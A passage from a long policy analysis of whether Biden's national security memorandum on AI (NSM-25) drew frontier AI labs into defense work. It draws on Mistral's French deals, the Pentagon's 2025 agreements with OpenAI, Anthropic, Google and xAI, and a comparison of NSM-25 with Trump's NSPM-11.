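But officials were already worried in 2022, more than a year before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use and two years before Meta relaxed its own. That worry alone evidently wasn't enough to overcome the companies' reluctance.

It is also hard to tell whether companies' statements about China reflect conviction or lobbying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration, which described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" and then argued for policies that would help American AI companies. Public Seminar (2026), reviewing Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*, summarizes his argument that companies' views on China follow their business interests. In his account, startups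 such as OpenAI increasingly depend on a nationalist vision of technology to become profitable and want to restrict foreign access to American computing, while the chipmaker Nvidia wants to sell abroad and argues for more open trade. Executives may still believe what they say about China, but their statements are weak evidence that this belief led them to take defense work.

The war in Ukraine and the growth of defense technology go back further than any of these causes except the concern about China. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 showed what cheap drones and commercial software could do, and Chatham House (2026) credits the war with a significant rise in military spending around the world. Investors followed, and Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* recounts that by August 2024 even Y Combinator, a startup program best known for consumer companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash,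 had turned to defense. The labs were therefore joining a growing industry that no longer carried the stigma it had in 2018. This made all their moves easier, but it can't explain why they came in one month rather than another.

### Mistral and the French military

The best lab to compare with, among those outside the memorandum's reach, is Mistral, a French company that makes large language models. Biden had no authority over European defense ministries.

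On 10 February 2025, about ten weeks after OpenAI's deal with Anduril, Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defense company whose products include strike drones used in Ukraine. Helsing (2025) said the two would develop vision-language-action models, which combine images and language to control what a machine does. It said the models would help military systems interpret their surroundings, communicate with operators and support faster decisions. The companies did not disclose a price, duration or delivery date.

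On 4 March 2025, Mistral signed a preliminary agreement with AMIAD, the French defense ministry's AI agency. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the planned partnership involved both joint research, in areas such as robotics and models that run on board military equipment, and adapting some products for the French military.

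A three-year framework agreement followed in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reported that the agreement lets the armed forces and affiliated bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models and services. Mistral said it would adapt its models using defense data and run them on France's own infrastructure.

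Mistral's first deal looks much like OpenAI's with Anduril. In both, a language-model company joined a younger defense firm to develop battlefield technology, and the defense firm supplied the military expertise. This supports the view that defense technology companies in both Europe and the United States were looking for better models. Mistral's deal also shows that a lab could take this step when Biden had not given orders to the agencies it wanted to serve.

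The Europeans, however, gave different reasons. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, spoke of Europe's "strategic advantage", and the French ministry wanted technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology its forces would depend on. Neither announcement mentioned China. If American and European labs moved into defense work for the same underlying reason, it was probably commercial opportunity or government demand rather than the rivalry with China that American executives described.

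The most serious weakness of the comparison is that the French government was also drawing Mistral toward defense work. The Ministère des Armées created AMIAD in May 2024, five months before Biden signed the memorandum, and the agency had more than 100 staff by January 2025. Part of its job was to work out how the ministry should deal with AI companies. So Mistral's case suggests that a lab didn't need this particular memorandum to go into defense, but not that it would have done so without any government asking.

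Mistral also moved after the American labs and may have copied them. If the memorandum encouraged OpenAI, and OpenAI's example encouraged Mistral, then the memorandum influenced Mistral indirectly. Mistral also had some exposure to American demand, since Hays found that the Pentagon was testing Mistral's models by November 2024. Finally, Mistral is only one company, which makes for a small control group.

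### What studies say about the turn to defense

Toh and Ayoub combined procurement data with public records and expert interviews. They compared Palantir's growth with that of the 20 defense contractors closest to it in revenue in 2011, and made the same comparison for Anduril from 2019. Both companies far outgrew their peers. Toh and Ayoub trace the Pentagon's AI buying back to Project Maven in 2017, and its interest in the models behind chatbots to the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

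Toh and Ayoub discuss the memorandum as a set of safeguards, which they consider too weak. They don't present it as a reason for agencies to buy AI or for companies to sell it, and they don't test whether it had either effect. Their careful comparison is also of two companies that specialize in defense, which are a different kind of business from the labs.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with Pentagon ties increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The companies were evidently seeking influence over defense policy before the memorandum, although the totals combine AI labs with established contractors such as Palantir.

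The Pentagon's purchasing history is more directly relevant to the memorandum. In 2015 the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley, whose staff relied on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard contracting rules. The 2016 defense authorization act let the department take a successful prototype into production under such an agreement without holding another competition. The department made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. So it had a faster way to buy from newcomers years before Biden ordered a working group on the problem. Toh and Ayoub's article in the Bulletin, which doesn't mention the memorandum, reports that the department used these agreements for its 2025 deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google.

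Srnicek's explanation is a theory of political economy, not a statistical study. According to Public Seminar's review, he argues that AI companies need land, energy, minerals and light regulation for their data centers, and that only a friendly state can secure them all. The labs' cooperation with the military is part of their alliance with that state. The review dates the labs' policy changes from early 2024 and doesn't mention the memorandum. Still, Biden's orders on power and permits are the sort of help Srnicek has in mind. On this theory, the memorandum could have mattered to the labs as a sign of what the government would do for its partners, even if the memorandum's orders on defense purchasing came too late to draw them in.

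No known study isolates the memorandum's effect on the labs. These works cover a decade or more of change, so the fact that they omit one directive is only weak evidence that it didn't matter during six weeks in 2024. Procurement data can't settle the question either, since they record when an agency made an award rather than when a company became willing to accept one. Meta's decision to let the government use Llama wouldn't appear in such data, because the government didn't have to buy anything.

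## Did contracts and money follow?

In the summer of 2025, four frontier labs won Pentagon agreements worth up to $800 million in total, and by May 2026 the department had arranged to put several companies' AI on its classified networks. These deals roughly matched what Biden had asked for in the memorandum, but the Pentagon had wanted generative AI before he signed it. If the memorandum led to the purchases, the officials who made them should have cited it or used a procedure it created.

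### Two committees with no public record

The memorandum's first procurement deadline required the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to set up a working group on buying AI by 23 November 2024. No public record shows that the group met, or that it sent the recommendations on purchasing rules due on 22 May 2025.

There is just as little record of the AI National Security Coordination Group, which was due by 8 December. The White House (2024) had named the chief AI officers of the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as its co-chairs. It had also suggested that the group develop an "agile process" for buying, validating and delivering AI faster. AI labs would have noticed such a process if the group had produced one.

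Both groups could have met for months without outsiders knowing, because they reported only to other officials and Biden didn't require them to publish anything. Still, officials are usually happy to announce finished work. On 9 December 2024, Ben Buchanan told a CSIS audience that the administration had completed "100 percent" of the tasks in its 2023 executive order on time. No comparable public tally exists for the memorandum's tasks.

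In April 2025, the month before the working group's recommendations were due, Trump's budget office issued its own memorandum on acquiring AI efficiently. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes it as an effort to help agencies improve how they acquire AI. This doesn't show what became of Biden's group, but agencies now had purchasing guidance from the new administration.

### The orders that agencies did carry out

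Other parts of the memorandum had visible results within weeks. The step in this period with the most direct link to Biden's text came on 20 November 2024, when the AI Safety Institute announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by the institute's parent agency, NIST, says the effort put into practice an approach to AI safety "directed by the recent National Security Memorandum on AI".

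The taskforce brought together the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its members were to share expertise, develop tests and jointly check models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce continued after Biden left office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

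The TRAINS taskforce bought nothing, but its Pentagon members included the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which signed agreements with four labs the following summer. CDAO staff may have learned something useful about the labs or their models through TRAINS, though no document connects the taskforce to those agreements.

The intelligence agencies' new legal guidance dealt more directly with procurement. In late November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim rules on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models that the labs sell. The law firm Hunton's summary, *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, presents the guidance as a response to both the memorandum and the 2023 executive order.

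Intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans only for approved purposes, and labs train their models on text that includes such information. An agency that brought a model onto its own computers might therefore count as collecting everything in the training data. According to Hunton, the guidance treats an agency as having "acquired" a model when it hosts the model or gets access that the general public doesn't have. Acquiring the model doesn't necessarily mean acquiring its training data, although that depends on the facts.

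The guidance was probably more useful to a cautious agency lawyer than a working group, because it gave an intelligence agency a basis for using a commercial model without treating the whole training set as collected intelligence. Biden had asked for something very similar in Section 4.1(g), which told the agencies to review their policies on models trained on Americans' personal information. The guidance also referred staff to the Framework. So the memorandum and the earlier executive order did affect how intelligence agencies could adopt a lab's product. But the guidance came out after Meta and Anthropic had announced their defense work, and it didn't change how anyone awarded contracts.

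Smaller traces of the memorandum also appear in other official documents. The Department of Defense (2024) linked to it in a statement on its AI governance. In June 2026, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) quoted guidance from the intelligence director's office that defines frontier AI in the same words as NSM-25. Biden's definition was evidently still in use in the month Trump rescinded the memorandum.

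### The Pentagon's $100 million

On 11 December 2024, 48 days after the signing, the Pentagon announced an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed up its use of generative AI. CDAO would run the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for dealing with commercial technology companies. Radha Plumb, who headed CDAO, said the cell would start with $100 million.

Among the Pentagon's purchases, the cell is the best candidate for a response to Biden's orders, and its timing fits, but Plumb traced it to earlier work. She told reporters that the department was closing Task Force Lima, its study group on generative AI, and setting up the cell "to concretely implement their recommendations", according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The Pentagon had started the task force in 2023, before Biden commissioned the memorandum. The department's web page,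 CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, also says the cell gives priority to uses that the task force identified.

Plumb worked for Biden and was speaking seven weeks after he signed the memorandum, so she had good reason to credit it if it had led to the cell. She may have mentioned it elsewhere, and it may have helped her get approval, but the explanation she gave is enough to account for the cell without it.

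The $100 million came from research funds for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to DefenseScoop. Fiscal 2024 had ended on 30 September, so part of the money was budgeted before the memorandum.

Little of it was obviously meant for frontier labs. Plumb set aside $35 million for four pilot projects using frontier AI. The combatant commands and other military organizations would run them in 90-day stages. About $5 million would pay for quick experiments with users, and another part for "sandboxes" where staff could test AI on government networks. Plumb also announced $40 million in research awards for small and non-traditional businesses working on generative AI, according to a Pentagon news story that the 315th Airlift Wing republished.

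Biometric Update reported that by July 2025 the Pentagon had also finished testing language models used in military healthcare and had found more than 800 potential problems. The tests were useful, but they were not a large purchase of Claude or ChatGPT.

### Four agreements on the same terms

The larger awards came under Trump. On 16 June 2025 CDAO gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and on 14 July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI separate agreements on the same terms. The Pentagon's list shows xAI's agreement under the name AIQ Phase LLC.

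The Defense Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War after these awards, publishes a daily notice of its larger contracts. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". OpenAI was to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning military operations and office work, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) has almost identical entries for the other three companies.

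The Pentagon had used these agreements for years to buy from newcomers without applying the standard contracting rules. Prototype agreements pay for research and trial versions of new technology, as Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* explains, so they suit a buyer that doesn't yet know exactly what it wants.

CDAO wanted the labs to build "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of just answering a question, but it said little about what the workflows would do. In Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), an official compared them to virtual assistants that handle mundane tasks. OpenAI told the same reporter that its ban on weapons work still applied.

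CDAO (2025) said it had "exercised its organic acquisition authority" to make the awards, meaning it had used its own power to sign contracts. It also described a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) connected the awards with long-standing pressure from Congress to buy commercial technology, and with new orders from Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to buy more of it.

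Neither CDAO's press release nor either contract notice mentions the memorandum. The omission is weak evidence about the memorandum's influence, since the notices are formulaic and an official in Trump's Pentagon had no reason to praise a Biden directive. CDAO had also lost people who might have carried out the memorandum's orders. Breaking Defense reported in June that key posts had been empty since the change of president and that cuts to the office were rumored.

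The companies presented the awards partly as a continuation of earlier work. OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government alongside its award, bringing together its existing public-sector projects. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said national security was where the company's "earliest federal deployments began more than a year ago". By his account, Anthropic had national security users before mid-July 2024, at least three months before Biden signed the memorandum.

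### Two million dollars each

The headline figure of $800 million is the most that CDAO could pay if it used every option in all four agreements. A company can count only on the money the government has "obligated", or legally committed, which was $1,999,998 for each agreement at the time of award.

The four labs together started with just under $8 million, one percent of the total reported in the news. On the day of the July awards, the Army committed $9,972,000 to renovating buildings at a base in New Jersey. The Pentagon also exercised a five-year option for patient monitors worth up to $450 million, more than twice any lab's ceiling.

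CDAO guaranteed only one percent of OpenAI's award and later gave the company another year to finish. Breaking Defense had contrasted the award with big IT contracts that spread a huge total over several years and guarantee only a small part of it, but the award now looks less different from them than that contrast suggested.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record, last modified on 31 March 2026, shows that extension. The end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the potential value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999, probably because an official had to enter some amount to process the extension. Nine months into the agreement, the total committed was still $2.0 million.

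For Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* also lists $2.0 million, but the record dates from August 2025, a month after the award, so CDAO could have added money later. Anthropic always described its agreement as lasting two years, but the Pentagon cancelled it in early 2026.

These records probably understate what the labs earned from defense. Other offices could sign their own agreements, and in October 2025 US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than CDAO had committed under the much better-known award. The military also reached the labs' models through other suppliers. CDAO said it was offering commercial models through an Army service powered by Ask Sage and through platforms such as Maven Smart System. The records list the Pentagon's payment under the supplier's name when a supplier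 resells access to Claude or GPT, and they may omit classified spending entirely.

The records can't give a total, but they show that very little money had moved under the most publicized awards by the spring of 2026, at least in OpenAI's case.

### What the sums suggest about motive

In June 2025, OpenAI reported $10 billion in annualized revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at the rate it was earning then. Comparing the Pentagon's money with that figure helps show how much the money could have mattered.

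| Amount | Share of OpenAI's annualized revenue | Time OpenAI needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,999,998 committed to OpenAI | 0.02% | Under two hours |
| $200 million ceiling for OpenAI | 2% | About a week |
| $800 million for all four labs | 8% | About a month |

The combined maximum value of the four labs' Pentagon contracts was less than a tenth of OpenAI's annual revenue. OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors in March, two hundred times the $200 million maximum of its own Pentagon contract.

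Google is far larger than OpenAI, so $200 million would have mattered even less to it. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI in mid-2025 but growing fast. By February 2026 it was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year, and Fortune (2026) called losing the contract "not a huge blow". The contract's ceiling was about one percent of that revenue, or about half a percent a year if spread over two years. xAI probably had the least revenue of the four and might have cared most about the full $200 million, but it too could count on only $2 million.

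Planned spending on data centers was far larger than the four contract ceilings combined. At the CSIS event in December 2024, the interviewer, Gregory Allen, put planned investment by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon at $300 billion for 2025. Buchanan replied, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" The four ceilings total about a quarter of one percent of the $300 billion.

The labs therefore probably did not take defense work for its immediate income, but they may have expected that income to grow. The federal government spends about $140 billion a year on technology, by Fortune's estimate, and only a fraction of that went to AI. A company that learned the contracting system early, and whose prototype could lead directly to a production contract, might hope to win a good share of the spending later.

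The labs behaved as if they expected this. xAI launched a government business alongside its award, as OpenAI had done a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI wanted federal, state, local and national security customers and planned custom models for classified settings. Weeks earlier, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. xAI still pursued government work, under a president who had no attachment to Biden's policies.

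The civilian deals that summer support the same conclusion. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. GSA (2025) called it "another" deal under its OneGov program, which seeks terms for the whole government at once. At that price, Anthropic wasn't making the deal for that year's revenue. It presumably wanted officials to get used to Claude, and perhaps wanted some goodwill.

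Meta, whose Llama models the military could already use for free, received none of the four CDAO awards.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal website where its staff can use commercial AI models. More than 1.3 million of them had adopted it by the following May, according to a GeekWire figure in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). "Adopted" could mean anything from daily use to a single login. Even so, the small trials of 2024 didn't approach this scale, and Sullivan had meant this kind of adoption when he spoke of getting the models onto the field. No known document links the platform to the memorandum.

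In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models in classified environments, and it hoped the terms would "help create a pathway for other labs". It also reported that the Pentagon planned to set up a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and defense officials. Biden had told the Pentagon in October 2024 to keep up regular contact with AI companies, so it is a little surprising that the department was still planning such a group sixteen months later. Officials may have been talking to the labs one at a time.

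The wider agreements followed on 1 May. SiliconANGLE named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. Anthropic wasn't among them, because the Trump administration had designated it a supply chain risk in February. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet from June, counted eight companies and said they would deploy their AI on the department's classified networks, but didn't name them or give the value of the deals.

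NSM-25 was still formally in force in May 2026, including Biden's order to speed up the approval and accreditation of AI for national security systems. These agreements are the kind of result that order was meant to produce. But the Trump administration listed them among its own achievements, and in the same fact sheet accused NSM-25 of burdening the adoption of AI. Officials might well have concealed that Biden's order had helped them, but it is less likely that they had spent a year carrying out a directive they saw as an obstacle when they could have used Trump's orders or their own authority.

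### Did the memorandum change how agencies bought AI?

The Pentagon's known purchases almost certainly did not result from the memorandum. The best evidence is the type of contract. Biden's working group was to recommend changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government contracts, but CDAO made the four awards through other transaction agreements, which fall outside it. The new rules wouldn't have governed those awards even if the group had met every deadline and the council had accepted every recommendation.

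The council also had too little time to change any rules, because CDAO signed with OpenAI just 25 days after the recommendations were due.

The memorandum may have worked less formally, by showing Pentagon staff that the president wanted frontier models and that nobody would get into trouble for buying them. The awards resemble what Biden asked for, in that they went by a quick route to leading labs, including some with little experience of defense contracting. CDAO staff had also taken part in the testing taskforce. But the Pentagon had been trying to buy from technology companies in this way for a decade, and Task Force Lima had already recommended more generative AI pilots. Biden's memorandum may still have encouraged someone in CDAO, but by the summer of 2025 staff also had a new president and a new defense secretary telling them to hurry.

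Trump's replacement for the memorandum, NSPM-11, suggests that the procurement problem remained. It gave agencies 120 days to review and update their purchasing so that they could bring in new models quickly, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Biden's working group had 210 days for a similar assignment, but if it did finish, its work hadn't satisfied the next administration.

The intelligence agencies are the main uncertainty. They received the only guidance on acquiring models that the memorandum helped produce, and they had been Anthropic's first intended national security customers. They also publish far less than the Pentagon about what they buy. If the memorandum led an agency to sign a contract it would otherwise have delayed, the public could easily be unaware of it.

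## What did the Trump administration keep, and what did it drop?

Biden's departure allows a rough test of how much his memorandum mattered. If NSM-25's authority had drawn the labs into defense work, they should have slowed that work after he left office in January 2025. NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, 88 under Biden and 501 under Trump.

The test is rough because Trump also wanted the military to adopt AI. It can help separate the effect of Biden's memorandum from the effect of government demand in general, but it can't show what the labs would have done if the government had not wanted their models.

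### In force without its author

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned NSM-25, but left NSM-25 itself in force. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with Trump's policy of American dominance in AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, somewhat overstates the new order's scope by describing it as telling officials to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. The review clearly covered NSM-25, which begins by citing section 4.8 of the revoked order as its basis.

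NSM-25's survival was not a great surprise. During the transition, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but also that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations and that some of the memorandum's positions resembled those of his first term. In the spring of 2025, the host of Just Security's podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* listed the memorandum among the Biden policies that were "still in place". This doesn't show that anyone in the new administration supported it. The reviewers may have approved it or put off dealing with it.

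Meanwhile, the policies around NSM-25 were changing. Biden had intended the Framework as the national security counterpart to the 2024 guidance for civilian agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). On 3 April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced that guidance. It kept the chief AI officers and still required safeguards for "high-impact AI", so the break with Biden was smaller than Trump's language suggested.

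OMB's new guidance exempted AI in national security systems and, in a footnote, referred agencies to other policies for those systems. It listed the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, but left out NSM-25 and the Framework. The listed policies were only examples, but Biden had issued NSM-25, the government's main policy on the subject, less than six months earlier. OMB would surely have mentioned it if it had wanted agencies to follow it.

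### What agencies went on doing

Some of the work Biden ordered continued. The testing taskforce carried on under a renamed institute, and intelligence officials were still using NSM-25's definition of frontier AI in 2026.

NSM-25 may also have led to advice on protecting the data used in AI systems, which the NSA's AI Security Center, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published with foreign partners in May 2025. Executive Gov (2025) reported that the advice covered risks from data suppliers, maliciously altered data and data that changes over time. Biden had used NSM-25 to ask the same three agencies to publish unclassified guidance on AI security. But protecting computer systems is their ordinary job, and they might well have published this advice without his request.

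The best evidence of what the administration kept and dropped would be the progress reports that seven departments and agencies were due to submit by 21 July 2025 and every year after. The White House told them to give a "detailed accounting" of their work on every task, including those in the classified annex. The reports were to go to the president through the national security adviser, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone wrote them.

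The publicly visible work is mostly technical, on testing and security, which the agencies had their own reasons to continue. There is no comparable sign that a Pentagon official bought a model because NSM-25 was still in force.

### Trump's own push for military AI

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the plan describes a worldwide contest over AI standards, with military and economic power also at stake.

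The plan urged the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". It recommended that the Pentagon list tasks to automate, create a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also called for new security standards for data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists national security assessments among its priorities. Like Biden, the plan assigned the Commerce Department's institute to lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks.

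Much of the work under NSM-25 could have continued under the Action Plan. An executive order issued with the plan added a requirement that agencies buy only language models that met standards of accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality.

The Pentagon went further in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also created a board that could waive requirements that weren't set by Congress. The board's targets included the slow authorizations that Biden had addressed in a single sentence with no deadline.

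Hegseth also wanted Pentagon contracts to let the department put a supplier's AI to "any lawful use". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

On paper, Hegseth's policy could coexist with the Framework, which still applied, because the Framework limited what agencies did and his policy limited what suppliers could refuse. But he reversed the Biden administration's reasoning. Biden's officials thought companies and civil servants would be more willing to take part if the government accepted limits, whereas Hegseth wanted companies to give up their own limits.

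Most of the labs accepted this or something close to it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by then, joined the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, almost four months after Hegseth's order.

The labs therefore did not need Biden's backing, or a White House that emphasized safeguards, to stay in defense work. This is evidence against the idea that NSM-25's authority was driving them, but weaker evidence on whether they needed NSM-25 to begin. A lab that has hired cleared staff, changed its rules and got through the arguments with its employees has already done most of what entry requires, so it has less reason to leave when the policy changes.

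### Two memorandums compared

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" with NSPM-11. Biden's memorandum was nearly 40 pages long by CSIS's count, while NSPM-11 is six pages long according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026).

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Act "with responsible speed" | Make the most advanced models available "without delay" |
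| New suppliers | A working group recommends changes to government-wide rules within 210 days | Agencies update their own purchasing within 120 days to bring in models from several vendors |
| Testing | A civilian institute leads voluntary tests before public release; the NSA and Energy Department run classified ones | The NSA and the intelligence director write standard tests for national security uses |
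| Limits on use | Nine prohibited purposes and safeguards for high-impact uses, in the Framework | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance; a governance policy due within 90 days |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Directive 3000.09 updated within 90 days, then reviewed every year |
| International norms | A strategy to promote shared norms for AI | A strategy for working with allies against foreign AI threats |
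| Suppliers that act against the policy | No duty to end contracts | Agencies end their contracts after repeated conduct; waivers last up to a year |

The Trump administration most clearly kept the government's demand for frontier models. Biden had called for partnership with industry, and Trump ordered agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships". Both presidents also offered the labs protection, but Trump's offer was more concrete. He gave agencies 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies, which could include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, securing data centers and staging mock attacks. He singled out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

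Trump shortened the process for adopting new purchasing rules by having agencies change their own procedures. He wanted to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

In his contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who had worked on military AI in Biden's Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" behind the rhetoric. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. Horowitz is right that the two presidents wanted to buy much the same things. *Speed Over Caution* describes the change in safeguards better, but it exaggerates Biden's caution, since his national security adviser had feared above all that agencies would move too slowly.

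### Testing moves to the security agencies

The AI Safety Institute led civilian testing under Biden. In NSPM-11, Trump didn't mention the institute's successor, and the Commerce Secretary isn't among the fifteen officials he addressed. He gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the intelligence director 120 days to submit standard testing methods. A planned computing roadmap would include a test range for national security uses of AI.

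Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes this as bringing testing "in-house". That is broadly right, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of test. The institute tested models for dangerous abilities, while the agency buying a model judged whether it was fit for military or intelligence work. NSPM-11 deals with fitness for use, so it didn't simply transfer the institute's job to the NSA.

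Trump addressed testing before public release in an executive order signed three days earlier. Axios reported that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. According to Klare, the NSA would decide which models counted as "covered". Labs could still volunteer for testing, as under Biden, but security agencies now had a much larger role in it.

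This could make it easier for a lab to move from safety testing to defense work, because an NSA team that has already examined a model's cyber abilities knows what the model might be useful for.

### What happened to the limits

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, and the largest loss was the Framework. The short list of limits in NSPM-11 covers much less. It rules out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which was already prohibited. The public text does not repeat the Framework's requirement for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions or its conditions for estimating civilian casualties, although other policies may still cover both.

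In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organization EPIC objected that Trump told agencies to respect constitutional rights without explaining how, after scrapping a document that had set out concrete steps. It also pointed out that he referred to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution and privacy law also protect many noncitizens in the United States.

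EPIC was right that agencies lost the Framework on 5 June and got nothing comparable that day. But Trump had ordered the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and military networks, to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems by 3 September. He asked them to keep it as close as appropriate to the April 2025 civilian guidance, which requires testing and other safeguards for high-impact AI. A policy that closely followed that guidance would restore part of what he had removed.

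Horowitz welcomed NSPM-11's emphasis on human accountability, which he thought consistent with Biden's policy, but he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. That trust matters to companies too, because a promise that commanders will answer for misuse reassures a supplier only if the supplier expects it to be enforced.

### Foreign rules as a possible threat

Biden devoted a section of NSM-25 to international cooperation. The State Department was to write a strategy for promoting shared standards on military and civilian AI, drawing on agreements at the G7 and the United Nations. The strategy was due by 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office. One of the agencies assigned to help was the US Agency for International Development, which the new administration was already dismantling. Biden also wanted the Pentagon to study which allies could develop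 and share AI systems with the United States.

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of either task. Trump told the intelligence director to prioritize studying foreign AI technologies, uses, "governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. He gave the State Department the new job of sharing those findings with allies and working with them against the threats. Intelligence agencies were now to watch foreign AI rules, which Biden had hoped to shape through cooperation.

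This is probably the sharpest reversal in the document, but it had little to do with drawing companies into defense work. The labs wanted common international standards because they sell abroad. None had made such standards a condition of taking defense work.

### A duty to end contracts

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies.

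Agencies can end a contract "for default", meaning the supplier broke it, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. They could already end most contracts for convenience, so Trump turned an existing power into something closer to an instruction. The rule also covers subcontractors, which matters because labs such as Anthropic reached military users through Palantir and other intermediaries.

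Freedberg's sources agreed that the provision came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The White House text does not mention usage policies, though news reports tend to describe the provision as a ban on companies that restrict how the government uses their models. The text is also broader than that description in one respect, because a company can lose its contracts for acting against any of the policies in section 2, such as the one on ideological bias. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advised AI suppliers to expect those policies to appear as contract requirements.

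The closest provision in Biden's NSM-25 was meant to get defense and intelligence agencies to warn one another when a contractor's AI system showed risks to safety or civil rights.

The purpose of waivers also changed. The Framework let an official excuse an agency from a safeguard, while NSPM-11 lets an agency head exempt a supplier from exclusion for up to a year at a time if national security requires it. The agency head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

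The new rule gives companies that already sell to the government a strong reason to comply, but it could deter companies still deciding whether to start, because they might later lose every national security contract at once over a single disagreement. Biden had no comparable way to pressure companies, and relied on making the work easier and more respectable.

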